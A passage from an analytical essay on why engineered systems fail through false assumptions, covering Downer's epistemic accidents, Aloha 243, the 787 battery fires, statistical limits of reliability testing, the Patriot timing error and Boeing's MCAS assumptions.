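Downer calls the result an *epistemic accident*, meaning one that occurs because an assumption about a technology proves false, although people had reasonable and logical grounds for it beforehand. In later work he calls much the same idea a "rational accident".

Most of this argument is persuasive even to readers who dismiss the sociology of knowledge. The second step requires only that a finite number of tests cannot cover every circumstance. But the conclusion could mean either that some error may slip past whatever checks engineers choose, or that some errors would slip past every check they could have chosen. The first claim follows from the steps and is enough to show that accidents will continue. Only the second would excuse the engineers in a particular case, and it needs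 evidence about that case. Downer accepts part of this, writing that his thesis should stand with or without Aloha, which he offers more as an illustration than as proof.

### How this differs from Turner and Perrow

Downer was answering two older theories. In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found that unheeded warnings had preceded them. He called such disasters failures of foresight because somebody could in principle have acted on the warnings, even if that might have been hard in practice. Downer objects that there may have been no warnings to heed. Every working system produces a stream of small oddities, and the important ones may be indistinguishable from the rest until an accident happens. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives an example that supports Downer. NASA's space shuttle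 programme was collecting 600 measures a month just before it lost Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the loss.

Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist, had already argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable, but for a different reason. His main example was Three Mile Island, where ordinary faults combined in a way the operators could not handle: the stuck valve, a leak from a blocked filter, closed backup valves and a hidden warning light. Perrow expected such combinations in systems that are complex, meaning that their parts interact in unfamiliar ways, and tightly coupled, meaning that events move too fast for people to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since trouble in one department rarely spreads to the others.

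Engineers learn very little about valves from a normal accident in this sense, and the same coincidence will probably never happen again. An epistemic accident comes from a false belief that affects every aircraft of the same design, so it is likely to recur until somebody finds the cause. For example, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up after leaving Rome, one in January 1954 and the other in April. Investigators could not work out from the first crash that stress at the corners of the square windows was cracking the fuselage. Downer also expects epistemic accidents to be more common where designers use new materials or methods, whereas Perrow's theory links normal accidents to complexity and speed.

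Perrow's theory gives a reason to simplify a system or not to build it, and Downer's to change designs slowly and investigate each failure thoroughly.

### What people knew before the roof came off

The Aloha 243 accident followed years of warnings about the aircraft's lap joints. Airlines began to report corrosion in the joints in 1970, according to the FAA. Boeing issued instructions for sealing them that year and stopped using the design in 1972. In 1974 it told airlines to look for fatigue cracks there, although nobody had yet found any. By 1987 cracks had turned up at four joints, and Boeing raised its bulletin to alert status. The FAA then made some of the inspections compulsory for one pair of joints, but not for the joint that later failed, which Boeing's bulletin had also covered. An FAA employee testified that the agency chose that pair because statistics had shown it was the most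 likely to crack, and that it had also considered the amount of work involved.

The airline had further clues. In a letter to its president, the NTSB (1989) noted that Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s. Its aircraft were also making about three flights for every hour in the air, twice the rate Boeing had assumed when it planned their maintenance. In a second letter, to the FAA, the NTSB (1989) wrote that pilots and mechanics had come to accept the signs of corrosion as normal. A passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded flight 243 but did not mention it to the crew. In *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage.

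Downer replies that these signs look like warnings only in hindsight. Experts could see small cracks without recognizing the danger, because they did not know that a row of them could suddenly join up. The FAA's account partly supports him. It describes the joints' history as widely known but its implications as not fully understood, and adds that several tests and the fleet's record had seemed to confirm that the skin would flap open safely.

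His reply defends the designers of the 1960s better than it defends anyone in 1988. From 1974 there were reports that the tear straps were coming unglued, which bore directly on whether they would stop a crack. In 1981 another 737-200 broke up in flight over Taiwan because of corrosion in its lower fuselage. Together, these gave Boeing and the FAA good reason to test the straps again on an old and corroded fuselage, even though they did not show exactly how cracks at neighbouring rivets would behave.

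### One battery failure in 10 million hours

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises a broader problem for Downer. She writes that the hazards behind accidents had often been identified beforehand but left uncontrolled because they seemed too unlikely. One of her examples is the Boeing 787's lithium-ion battery. Boeing had estimated one battery event per 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000.

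In January 2013, a battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, and nine days later another battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the estimate was for venting, in which an overheated cell releases its contents.

Two events in 52,000 hours is one per 26,000 hours, about 385 times the estimated rate of one per 10 million hours. At the estimated rate, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours is 0.0052. If failures are independent, the chance of two or more is roughly half the square of that number, or about 1 in 74,000, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

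According to a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, the failure rates apparently came from service data on 14,000 cells of a similar design. The calculation therefore assumed that cells in a 787 would fail as rarely as the earlier ones had.

The second assumption was about severity. Boeing and its contractor Thales considered short circuits inside a cell, but assumed that, at worst, that cell would vent without a fire. At Boston the overheating spread to all eight cells. AINonline's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) reports that investigators found Boeing had given no engineering justification for the severity assumption and had not considered the consequences if it was false. So the designers had dismissed venting as rare and never analysed its spread from cell to cell.

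A test during development had appeared to support them, because a short circuit did not set off runaway overheating. But the JTSB, Japan's accident investigator, found that the battery box in that test lacked the ground wire it would have had on an aircraft. The test fits Downer's first step, in which a test leaves out something that turns out to matter. It does not support his conclusion, because the wire could have been connected without decades of testing or a new theory of batteries.

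Boeing's repair also weakens the case for calling such accidents unavoidable. Besides changing the battery, the company enclosed it in a steel box with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. This limits the harm from a battery fire even if nobody foresaw its cause. Designers can often contain failures they cannot foresee. But containment also rests on assumptions, and it can fail, as the tear straps did at Aloha.

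Leveson proposes that engineers ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, rather than how likely it is to fail. If it could, the designers should protect against the failure or at least keep checking the assumption, as in the monitoring programme she proposes. By that standard, Boeing could not have set aside the spread of a battery fire without evidence. But almost anything is possible, and Leveson allows engineers to ignore some events, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft. She concedes that plausibility may be a stand-in for likelihood, but argues that a rough yes or no leaves less room for error than a precise but unsupported figure.

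Her observation about past accidents is also limited, because investigators look back at the hazards that engineers wrongly dismissed and seldom at the far larger number they may have dismissed correctly. Still, her observation shows that many accidents are not of Downer's kind. He agrees, writing that many failures, perhaps most, result from organisational errors.

### Why airliners are so reliable

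In *Rational Accidents* (2023), Downer argues that the limits of tests and models should make near-perfect reliability impossible. He also examines why airliners crash less often than this argument implies.

In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer infers from accident rates that the critical systems of modern airliners run for more than a billion hours, on average, between failures. No manufacturer could demonstrate this in advance, since even 100 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to accumulate a billion hours. He describes the difficulty as a "march of nines". To raise reliability from 99.99 to 99.999 percent, engineers have to account for events that occur once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, and each further nine adds conditions that are ten times rarer.

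Downer argues that the aviation industry achieved its reliability by learning from its failures. It spent heavily on investigating accidents and near misses and kept the basic design of airliners stable for decades, so lessons from one generation still applied to the next. Manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials, for example, because they would have lost the use of much of what they knew about how aluminium ages. After the Aloha accident, engineers changed how they inspect and test old fuselages. The Flight Safety Foundation counts about 100 FAA orders on this type of fatigue damage.

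This explanation is consistent with the theory, since experience in service turns undiscovered conditions into known ones. It also means a new design inherits only part of the old one's safety record. Large lithium-ion batteries were new to airliners, so the 787 fits Downer's prediction that innovation brings surprises, even though better tests might have prevented its battery failures.

He goes further, writing that the rare airliner failures attributable to a manufacturer are "almost always" rational accidents. He gives no count, and he names exceptions. One is the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, apparently because its bolts were missing. He also attributes the earlier 737 MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings.

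### Deciding which class a case belongs to

Downer admits that a company could call any accident epistemic to escape blame, and he offers no simple rule for telling which ones deserve the name. The classes at the start of this section suggest a procedure:

1. Write down the assumption that failed. Choose a person or organisation, and a date when they could still have acted.
2. Set aside everything written after that date. Hindsight bias makes old clues look plainer than they were.
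3. Search that party's own records. If they mention the condition and give its rarity as the reason for leaving it out, it was dismissed. If they mention it without linking it to the hazard, it was unconnected.
4. If the party had no record of it, search more widely, among operators, suppliers, regulators and researchers. If one of them had described it, it was known elsewhere.
5. If the search finds nothing, treat the condition as undiscovered until an earlier document turns up. Then ask whether a test that was affordable at the time, and that someone had a reason to run, would have revealed it. If so, the condition was unknown but knowable. Only if no such test existed does Downer's term apply.

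Applied to Aloha 243, the procedure gives a different answer for each party.

| Party and date | What they had to go on | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's designers, before 1970 | A successful fatigue test, and no reports yet of corroded lap joints in service | Undiscovered, provisionally |
| The FAA, 1987 | A Boeing bulletin that covered the joint, and statistics suggesting that others were likelier to crack | Dismissed |
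| The FAA inspector responsible for Aloha, before the accident | No access to Boeing's evaluation, which had told the airline that its older 737s were deteriorating | Known elsewhere |
| Aloha's maintenance staff, 1988 | Visible corrosion, and a 7.5-inch crack found earlier on another aircraft | Unconnected |

The entry for the designers depends on when they learned that some joints were leaving the factory poorly bonded. The NTSB refers to early production difficulties with the glue. Salt-spray tests were already routine in the 1960s, so Boeing could have run one on a badly glued joint if it had a reason to. If the designers knew about the poor bonding at the time, they had that reason, and the weakness was knowable from the start. If they learned of it only from the corrosion reports of 1970, Downer's term fits the original design but not the 18 years that followed.

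## How likely is a condition that nobody has listed

Engineers can sometimes estimate the combined probability of all the conditions missing from their list, or at least put an upper limit on it, even though they can't estimate the probability of a particular condition they haven't thought of. They can also work out how much a doubtful assumption weakens a safety claim.

### Assumption coverage

The computer scientist David Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, sets out a calculation that he first published in 1992 for computers that have to keep working when some of their parts fail. *Assumption coverage* is the probability that an assumption made in the design holds in the real system. For an assumption X:

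Pr(property in the real system) = Pr(property, given X) × Pr(X) + ε

The remainder, ε, is the probability that X fails and the system has the desired property anyway.

Suppose a proof shows that an automatic train will stop before a red signal in all but one case in a million, provided that its wheels grip the rails. If the wheels grip on 9,999 approaches out of 10,000, the probability that they grip and the train stops is 0.999999 × 0.9999 = 0.999899. That leaves about 1.01 approaches in 10,000 unaccounted for. A perfect proof would only reduce that to 1.00. With the original proof, improving the grip so that it failed once in 100,000 approaches would reduce the figure to 0.11.

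A train on a slippery rail may still stop in time because it was going slowly, and ε accounts for such cases. Powell describes coverage as an upper bound on dependability. Strictly, it is an upper bound on the dependability that the proof alone can support, and including ε in the claim requires a separate argument about what happens when X is false.

An analyst who never writes an assumption down has in effect set its probability of holding to 1. If a claim depends on 100 independent assumptions, each with a coverage (probability of holding) of 0.9999, the probability that they all hold is only about 0.99. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, judges that misunderstood requirements and assumptions are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. If so, most of the risk depends on whether the assumptions hold, which is the factor analysts are least likely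 to calculate.

### The price of a weaker assumption

If assumption X implies assumption Y, then Y holds whenever X does, so Y, the weaker assumption, has at least as much coverage. Powell ranks assumptions this way and points out that weaker ones make design harder.

His main example is an assumption about how a computer fails. The strong assumption is that a failed unit crashes and goes silent. Under the weakest assumption, it may send anything, including a message that some receivers accept and others reject. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) illustrates the danger with electronic brakes. If a command is slightly outside its specification, the two left wheels might accept it while the two right wheels ignore it, and the car would swerve. To tolerate k failed units, a system needs k + 1 units if they only crash (two for a single failure), but 3k +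 1 if they can fail in any way (four for a single failure).

Powell compares such designs over a ten-hour mission, using units that fail once in five years on average. Each unit has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of failing during the mission. The four-unit system is lost if two units fail, which happens in about 3.1 of every 10 million missions. The two-unit system is lost if both units crash, which happens in about 0.5 of every 10 million missions, or if either unit fails in any way other than a clean crash. It is therefore safer than the four-unit system only if fewer than about 1 in 1,750 unit failures are of this other kind. If 1 in 100 are, the two-unit system is about 15 times as likely to be lost as the four-unit system.

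Kopetz reports experiments in which researchers deliberately caused faults and observed the timing of the failed computer's messages. Without an error detector, roughly 50 failures were silent for every one that was not. With a detector attached to each computer, the ratio rose to about 1,000 to 1. Neither ratio would justify the two-unit design in Powell's example, although both are only orders of magnitude and artificial faults may differ from natural ones.

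Weakening an assumption doesn't always make a system safer, because extra units bring extra failures. The A320's braking rules involved a similar trade-off. Accepting signals from one main leg and the nose wheel as evidence of landing, as the A330 does, assumes less about how the aircraft lands, but the designers then have to check again that an aircraft in the air can't produce the same signals.

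### Estimating what is missing from a list

Engineers can estimate Pr(X) from data when X is a recorded assumption about something they can observe, such as wheel grip. For conditions that nobody has listed, they can use a method named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing. The *unseen mass* is the total probability of kinds of condition that have not appeared in the data so far. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

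unseen mass ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once.

Suppose a test fleet makes 10,000 trips, and its engineers classify each trip by the most unusual condition the car met. If 40 kinds of condition turn up exactly once, the next trip has a chance of about 40/10,000, or 0.4 percent, of bringing a new kind. This is because a trip picked at random from the record has a 40 in 10,000 chance of being classified under a condition that appears in none of the other 9,999, and trip number 10,001 is in almost the same position.

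The estimate does not show how many kinds of condition are missing. A total of 0.4 percent could come from 40 kinds that each occur once in 10,000 trips, or from 4,000 that each occur once in a million. It also does not measure danger, since most new conditions may be harmless. If one in 50 were hazardous, a fleet making 1,000 trips a day would initially meet a new hazardous condition about every 12 days.

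### Blind-spot mass

A machine-learned system may also do badly in conditions that appear only a few times in its training data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the unseen mass to cover these conditions. It defines the blind-spot mass, Bₙ(τ), as the total probability of all states that appear fewer than τ times in n samples, where τ is a chosen threshold. When τ = 1, this is the unseen mass.

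Pal and colleagues measured blind-spot mass in 1,674 short recordings from wearable motion sensors, covering 12 activities such as walking and falling, and in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. With a threshold of five examples, it was about 95 percent in both datasets. They conclude that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use.

The 95 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because of how it was calculated. The paper describes the method as Good–Turing estimation, but its results use each state's share of the sample as that state's probability. The figure is therefore the proportion of samples that belong to states with fewer than five samples. Among the hospital records, that is about 261 of the 275 admissions. A state that never appeared gets a probability of zero, so with τ = 1 this calculation always gives zero, however much is missing.

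The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide the states. The paper lists counts for five of the 12 activities, and each has between 122 and 307 recordings, far above the threshold. The 95 percent figure came from dividing the activities further by sensor tilt and movement intensity. In a public dataset of 1,533 recordings from two people, finer divisions raised the number of states from 14 to 44 and then to 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. The mass would reach 100 percent if every sample had its own state. The sensor and hospital results may therefore match because of how the researchers chose to divide the states in each dataset.

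Two people are also too small a sample to represent everyone who might wear a sensor. Each recording in the public dataset shares half its length with the next, so an unusual movement could appear twice and no longer count as a kind seen once.

A system does not necessarily fail in a "blind" state. If 95 percent of the probability really were in such states, a model that was right 90 percent of the time overall would have to be right in at least 89 percent of blind cases. The paper's proposal to weight each state by the harm an error would cause is more useful, because a rare state such as a fall can then count for more than a common one such as walking.

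Good–Turing estimates also depend on how engineers divide conditions. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop for the first and continue when the way is clear, but wait at the second until the worker turns the sign. An engineer who files both under "person beside stop sign" will not count the second as new. It is sensible to separate conditions that call for different behaviour, but someone has to notice the difference first.

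### The rule of three

If no kind appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but this doesn't mean the true probability is zero. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit for such cases. If an event has probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it never happens in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

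Engineers can check a list of conditions by finalizing it, making another 10,000 trips and looking for any condition that isn't on it. If they find none, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the chance of an unlisted condition is 0.03 percent per trip. They have to finalize the list first, because if they added each new condition as it turned up, the list would always appear complete.

Even a long record without failures supports only a modest claim about safety. The Warsaw A320's 6,721 flights, if all counted as landings without an overrun, would have supported an upper limit of only about 1 in 2,240 on the chance of an overrun per landing.

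The same reasoning produces the best-known figure about testing driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20 percent would require 96 deaths and about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

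*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that mileage models of this kind use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula for a run without failures. The 8.8 billion figure does use the normal distribution, but the approximation is reasonable with 96 expected deaths. A commercial service can drive 275 million miles, as Waymo's fleet has shown, but a company that collects its evidence this way exposes the public to the risk while still measuring it.

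### Why testing runs out

Aviation's targets are much stricter. Rushby explains where the usual figure of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten subsystems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, then each failure must have a rate of about one in a billion hours for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime.

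In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a very low failure rate. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running ten copies would wait 114,155 years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

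Fixing bugs during testing does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen steadily as programmers removed its first six bugs, and assumed that the trend would continue. The program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Later bugs take so long to find because the bugs that cause failures most often appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

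They also give a simple formula for what a period without failures is worth. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99 percent chance of surviving a ten-hour flight, a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 0.1 percent chance of surviving another million. An observer has to see a billion hours without a failure before the program has an even chance of surviving another billion.

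Some critical systems are easier to test because they rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could reach the same target in 16 days if a system received one input a month and each input took a tenth of a second to test. An emergency shutdown system is closer to this case than a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Rushby considers testing feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000, and mentions a reactor protection system that engineers assessed this way.

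In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say they never proposed a fixed limit, although people often treat such figures as one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford, and cheaper computing has raised it. But as simulated tests become more numerous, doubts about the simulator start to matter more than the number of tests.

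Testers can also learn more from each run. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* notes that random testing may use nearly all its runs on safe cases, and raises the question of how to focus on rare ones while still accounting for how often they occur. For example, a simulator could make the car in front brake hard 1,000 times more often than real drivers do, and testers could then divide the resulting crash rate by 1,000. This works for hard braking because someone has already listed it and measured its frequency.

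### Heavy tails

Unlisted conditions are harder to deal with if there are very many of them and each is very rare. Statisticians call this a *heavy-tailed* distribution. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a driverless car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, and the other has 100,000, each a thousand times rarer. The table shows what happens in a billion miles of testing if the engineers fix every problem they find.

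| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds met at least once | Almost certainly all 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds met exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Almost certainly no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

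In the second world, a billion miles of driving and nearly 1,000 successful repairs make the car about 1 percent safer.

A company can tell which of the two worlds it is in by counting the kinds of surprise it has met exactly once. The overall rate of surprises is not enough, because it starts out the same in both. After 100 million miles, the engineers would have met about 100 surprises in either world. In the first, about 37 would be of a kind met only once, and in the second practically all of them would be. A company that keeps this count can therefore find out fairly early whether its repairs are likely to help, provided it divides surprises into kinds sensibly.

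Koopman chose his numbers for illustration, and his slide about the real world has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". The faults that appeared once in 5,000 years show that some large programs have had a long tail of rare faults, but they are weak evidence about roads. The example also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) suggests using road data to identify whole classes of unusual situation. Suppose the 100,000 kinds formed 1,000 classes of 100, and one repair fixed a whole class. A billion miles would then reveal about 632 classes, and repairing them would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles. A system's ability to generalise from one case to related ones can therefore matter as much as the distance it drives.

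Simulated driving can miss a rare event even over billions of miles. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical company that bases 10 billion simulated miles on 100 million miles of recorded driving. An event that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the recordings. If it is absent, it will also be missing from all 10 billion simulated miles unless somebody thinks to add it.

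### When tomorrow is not like yesterday

All these formulas assume that trials are independent and that future conditions will come from the same distribution as past ones. In Boeing's fatigue test on the 737, each pressurisation aged the metal, so later flights were riskier than earlier ones and the rule of three did not apply. The rule would have turned the test's 150,000 pressurisations into a limit of 1 failure in 50,000 flights, and nothing in the calculation would have shown that this limit was invalid.

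Test conditions can differ from service conditions even when nothing ages. Rushby requires testers to choose each case with exactly the probability it has in real operation. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same requirement to machine-learned classifiers. It measures reliability as the probability of misclassifying a random input, which has no meaning without an *operational profile*, a description of how often each input will occur in use. A company that tests mainly on easy roads has measured reliability for a mix of roads that may differ from the mix its customers drive on. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another.

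Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that every software update or change in surroundings may invalidate the evidence from a driverless car's earlier miles. If an update could affect any part of the driving, a cautious analyst would reset n to zero. Keeping the old miles requires an argument that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, and Airbus's experience with the L104 software shows how such an argument can fail.

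The formulas also assume that somebody recognises and records each condition. A hazard that no sensor registers, or that staff have come to regard as normal, never enters the count of kinds of condition seen once.

### What conservative Bayesian methods can repair

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, which is what the assessor believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini show that the conclusion can depend almost entirely on the prior. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million must have more or less believed that at the start.

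Conservative Bayesian methods reduce this danger. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence can support, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. For example, Rushby discusses the probability that a program is perfect, meaning it will never fail in service. Suppose an assessor puts this probability at 0.9 for an emergency shutdown system and has no view on how often an imperfect program would fail. Before any tests, the only safe assumption is that an imperfect program always fails, so the chance of failure when the system has to act could be as high as 0.1.

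Now suppose the system passes n = 10,000 realistic tests. If an imperfect program fails with probability p each time, the overall chance that the next demand ends in failure is

(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The conservative assessor uses the value of p that makes this largest, which is about 1 in 10,000. That is rare enough to escape the tests but common enough to matter. The resulting chance of failure is about 1 in 250,000, whereas an assessor who started with no opinion would get about 1 in 10,000. The prior belief therefore makes the claim 25 times stronger, even on the worst reading of the evidence.

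The method can't supply the 0.9. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for judging a development process by its record. After n successes in n attempts, and with no other knowledge, the probability that the next attempt will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight perfect programs in a row would therefore justify 0.9 for the ninth, but only if somebody could tell that the eight were perfect and that the ninth was the same sort of program.

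Even a small doubt about whether tests resembled real demands can cancel almost all of their benefit. Suppose the assessor is 99 percent sure that 10,000 tests did resemble them. By Powell's formula, the worst case rises from 1 in 250,000 to 0.99 × 1/250,000 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 100. Littlewood and Strigini now recommend treating such doubts as probabilities and including them in the claim.

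The figure of 1 in 100 is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the system always fails when conditions differ from the tests. To justify a lower figure, engineers need evidence of what the system does when its assumptions are false. Kopetz wants designers to prepare a "never-give-up" strategy for such cases, such as a disturbance that briefly stops all communication and disables several computers at once. In Powell's formula, a strategy that works increases ε but does not change Pr(X).

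## Why operators often learn of a bad assumption from a failure

Engineers can count new conditions and check doubtful assumptions only if the evidence reaches somebody who recognises it, which often happens only after an accident. Testers may leave out the same things the designers did, equipment may give no sign that it is outside the conditions it was designed for, and people who cope with a problem may see no reason to report it. Investigators have documented such obstacles in detail in two cases, a missile battery in 1991 and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019.

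### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office's report to Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

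When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would be next and then examined only a small region, called the range gate, around that point. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second after the crew switched it on, and the computer converted that count for the calculation using only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each tick added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second.

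| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times as far. The figures in metres imply a target moving at 2,000 metres per second, although GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed, the gate would still have been off by 575 metres.

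The Army designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. It expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place, to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5. The tracking error is proportional to both the target's speed and the running time. It hardly mattered in the original use, but 100 hours of running against a Mach 5 target made it about 60 times larger than four hours against a Mach 2 target, which was enough to be fatal.

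The crew had little chance of seeing the timing error build up. The computer discarded radar data from outside the range gate, so a misplaced gate excluded the missile that would have revealed the mistake. The computer would have treated that missile like a false first detection. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a battery that often shut down to move or load new software would have cleared the error without anyone noticing it.

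Recordings could have exposed the problem, but the Patriot had no built-in data recorder. US commanders chose not to attach portable recorders because they thought the devices might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The office corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and said a software change was coming. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on how difficult it was to arrange transport in wartime.

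The warning did not define "very long". Officials saw no need for more detail because they assumed that the Israelis were unusual and that no other battery would run long enough to lose its targets. According to GAO, they never used the Israeli data to work out when the system would become ineffective. The calculation is short, since a shift of 20 percent in eight hours is 2.5 percent an hour, which reaches 50 percent after 20 hours.

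The Project Office therefore knew how fast the error grew, while the crew at Dhahran knew how long their battery had been running. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have let the crew act on what the office knew, and following it would have taken less than five minutes a day. The office had learned that batteries did not run only for short periods, as it had assumed, but it then relied on a milder version of the same assumption, which it could have checked by asking the crews.

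### How Boeing tested the response of pilots

After the war, the Army ran an endurance test on the Patriot to check that running it for long periods caused no other problems. Testers who expect a battery to move every few hours have little reason to run such a test beforehand. They choose their test cases from W′, the world the designers have in mind, so a false statement in W′ can pass every test. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* lists inaccurate models and failure to test whole systems together as examples of poor testing in US defence projects.

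Boeing's tests for the 737 MAX had the same weakness. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engines and their housings tend to push the nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

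On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and counter it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately adjust the stabiliser, or "trim" the aircraft, to relieve the force on the control column, and if necessary follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation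 Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, adds that Boeing expected a response within three seconds, as FAA guidance allowed.

Because of this assumption about pilots, Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing therefore did not have to do two of the more rigorous analyses, including a fault tree, and MCAS was allowed to depend on a single sensor.

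Boeing had written these assumptions down and tested them in a simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser at the speed and for the time that MCAS would, and pilots responded. But the engineers did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that would cause the movement. In the real aircraft, that reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, and makes the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions, so the test contained a hidden assumption that the stabiliser problem would occur by itself.

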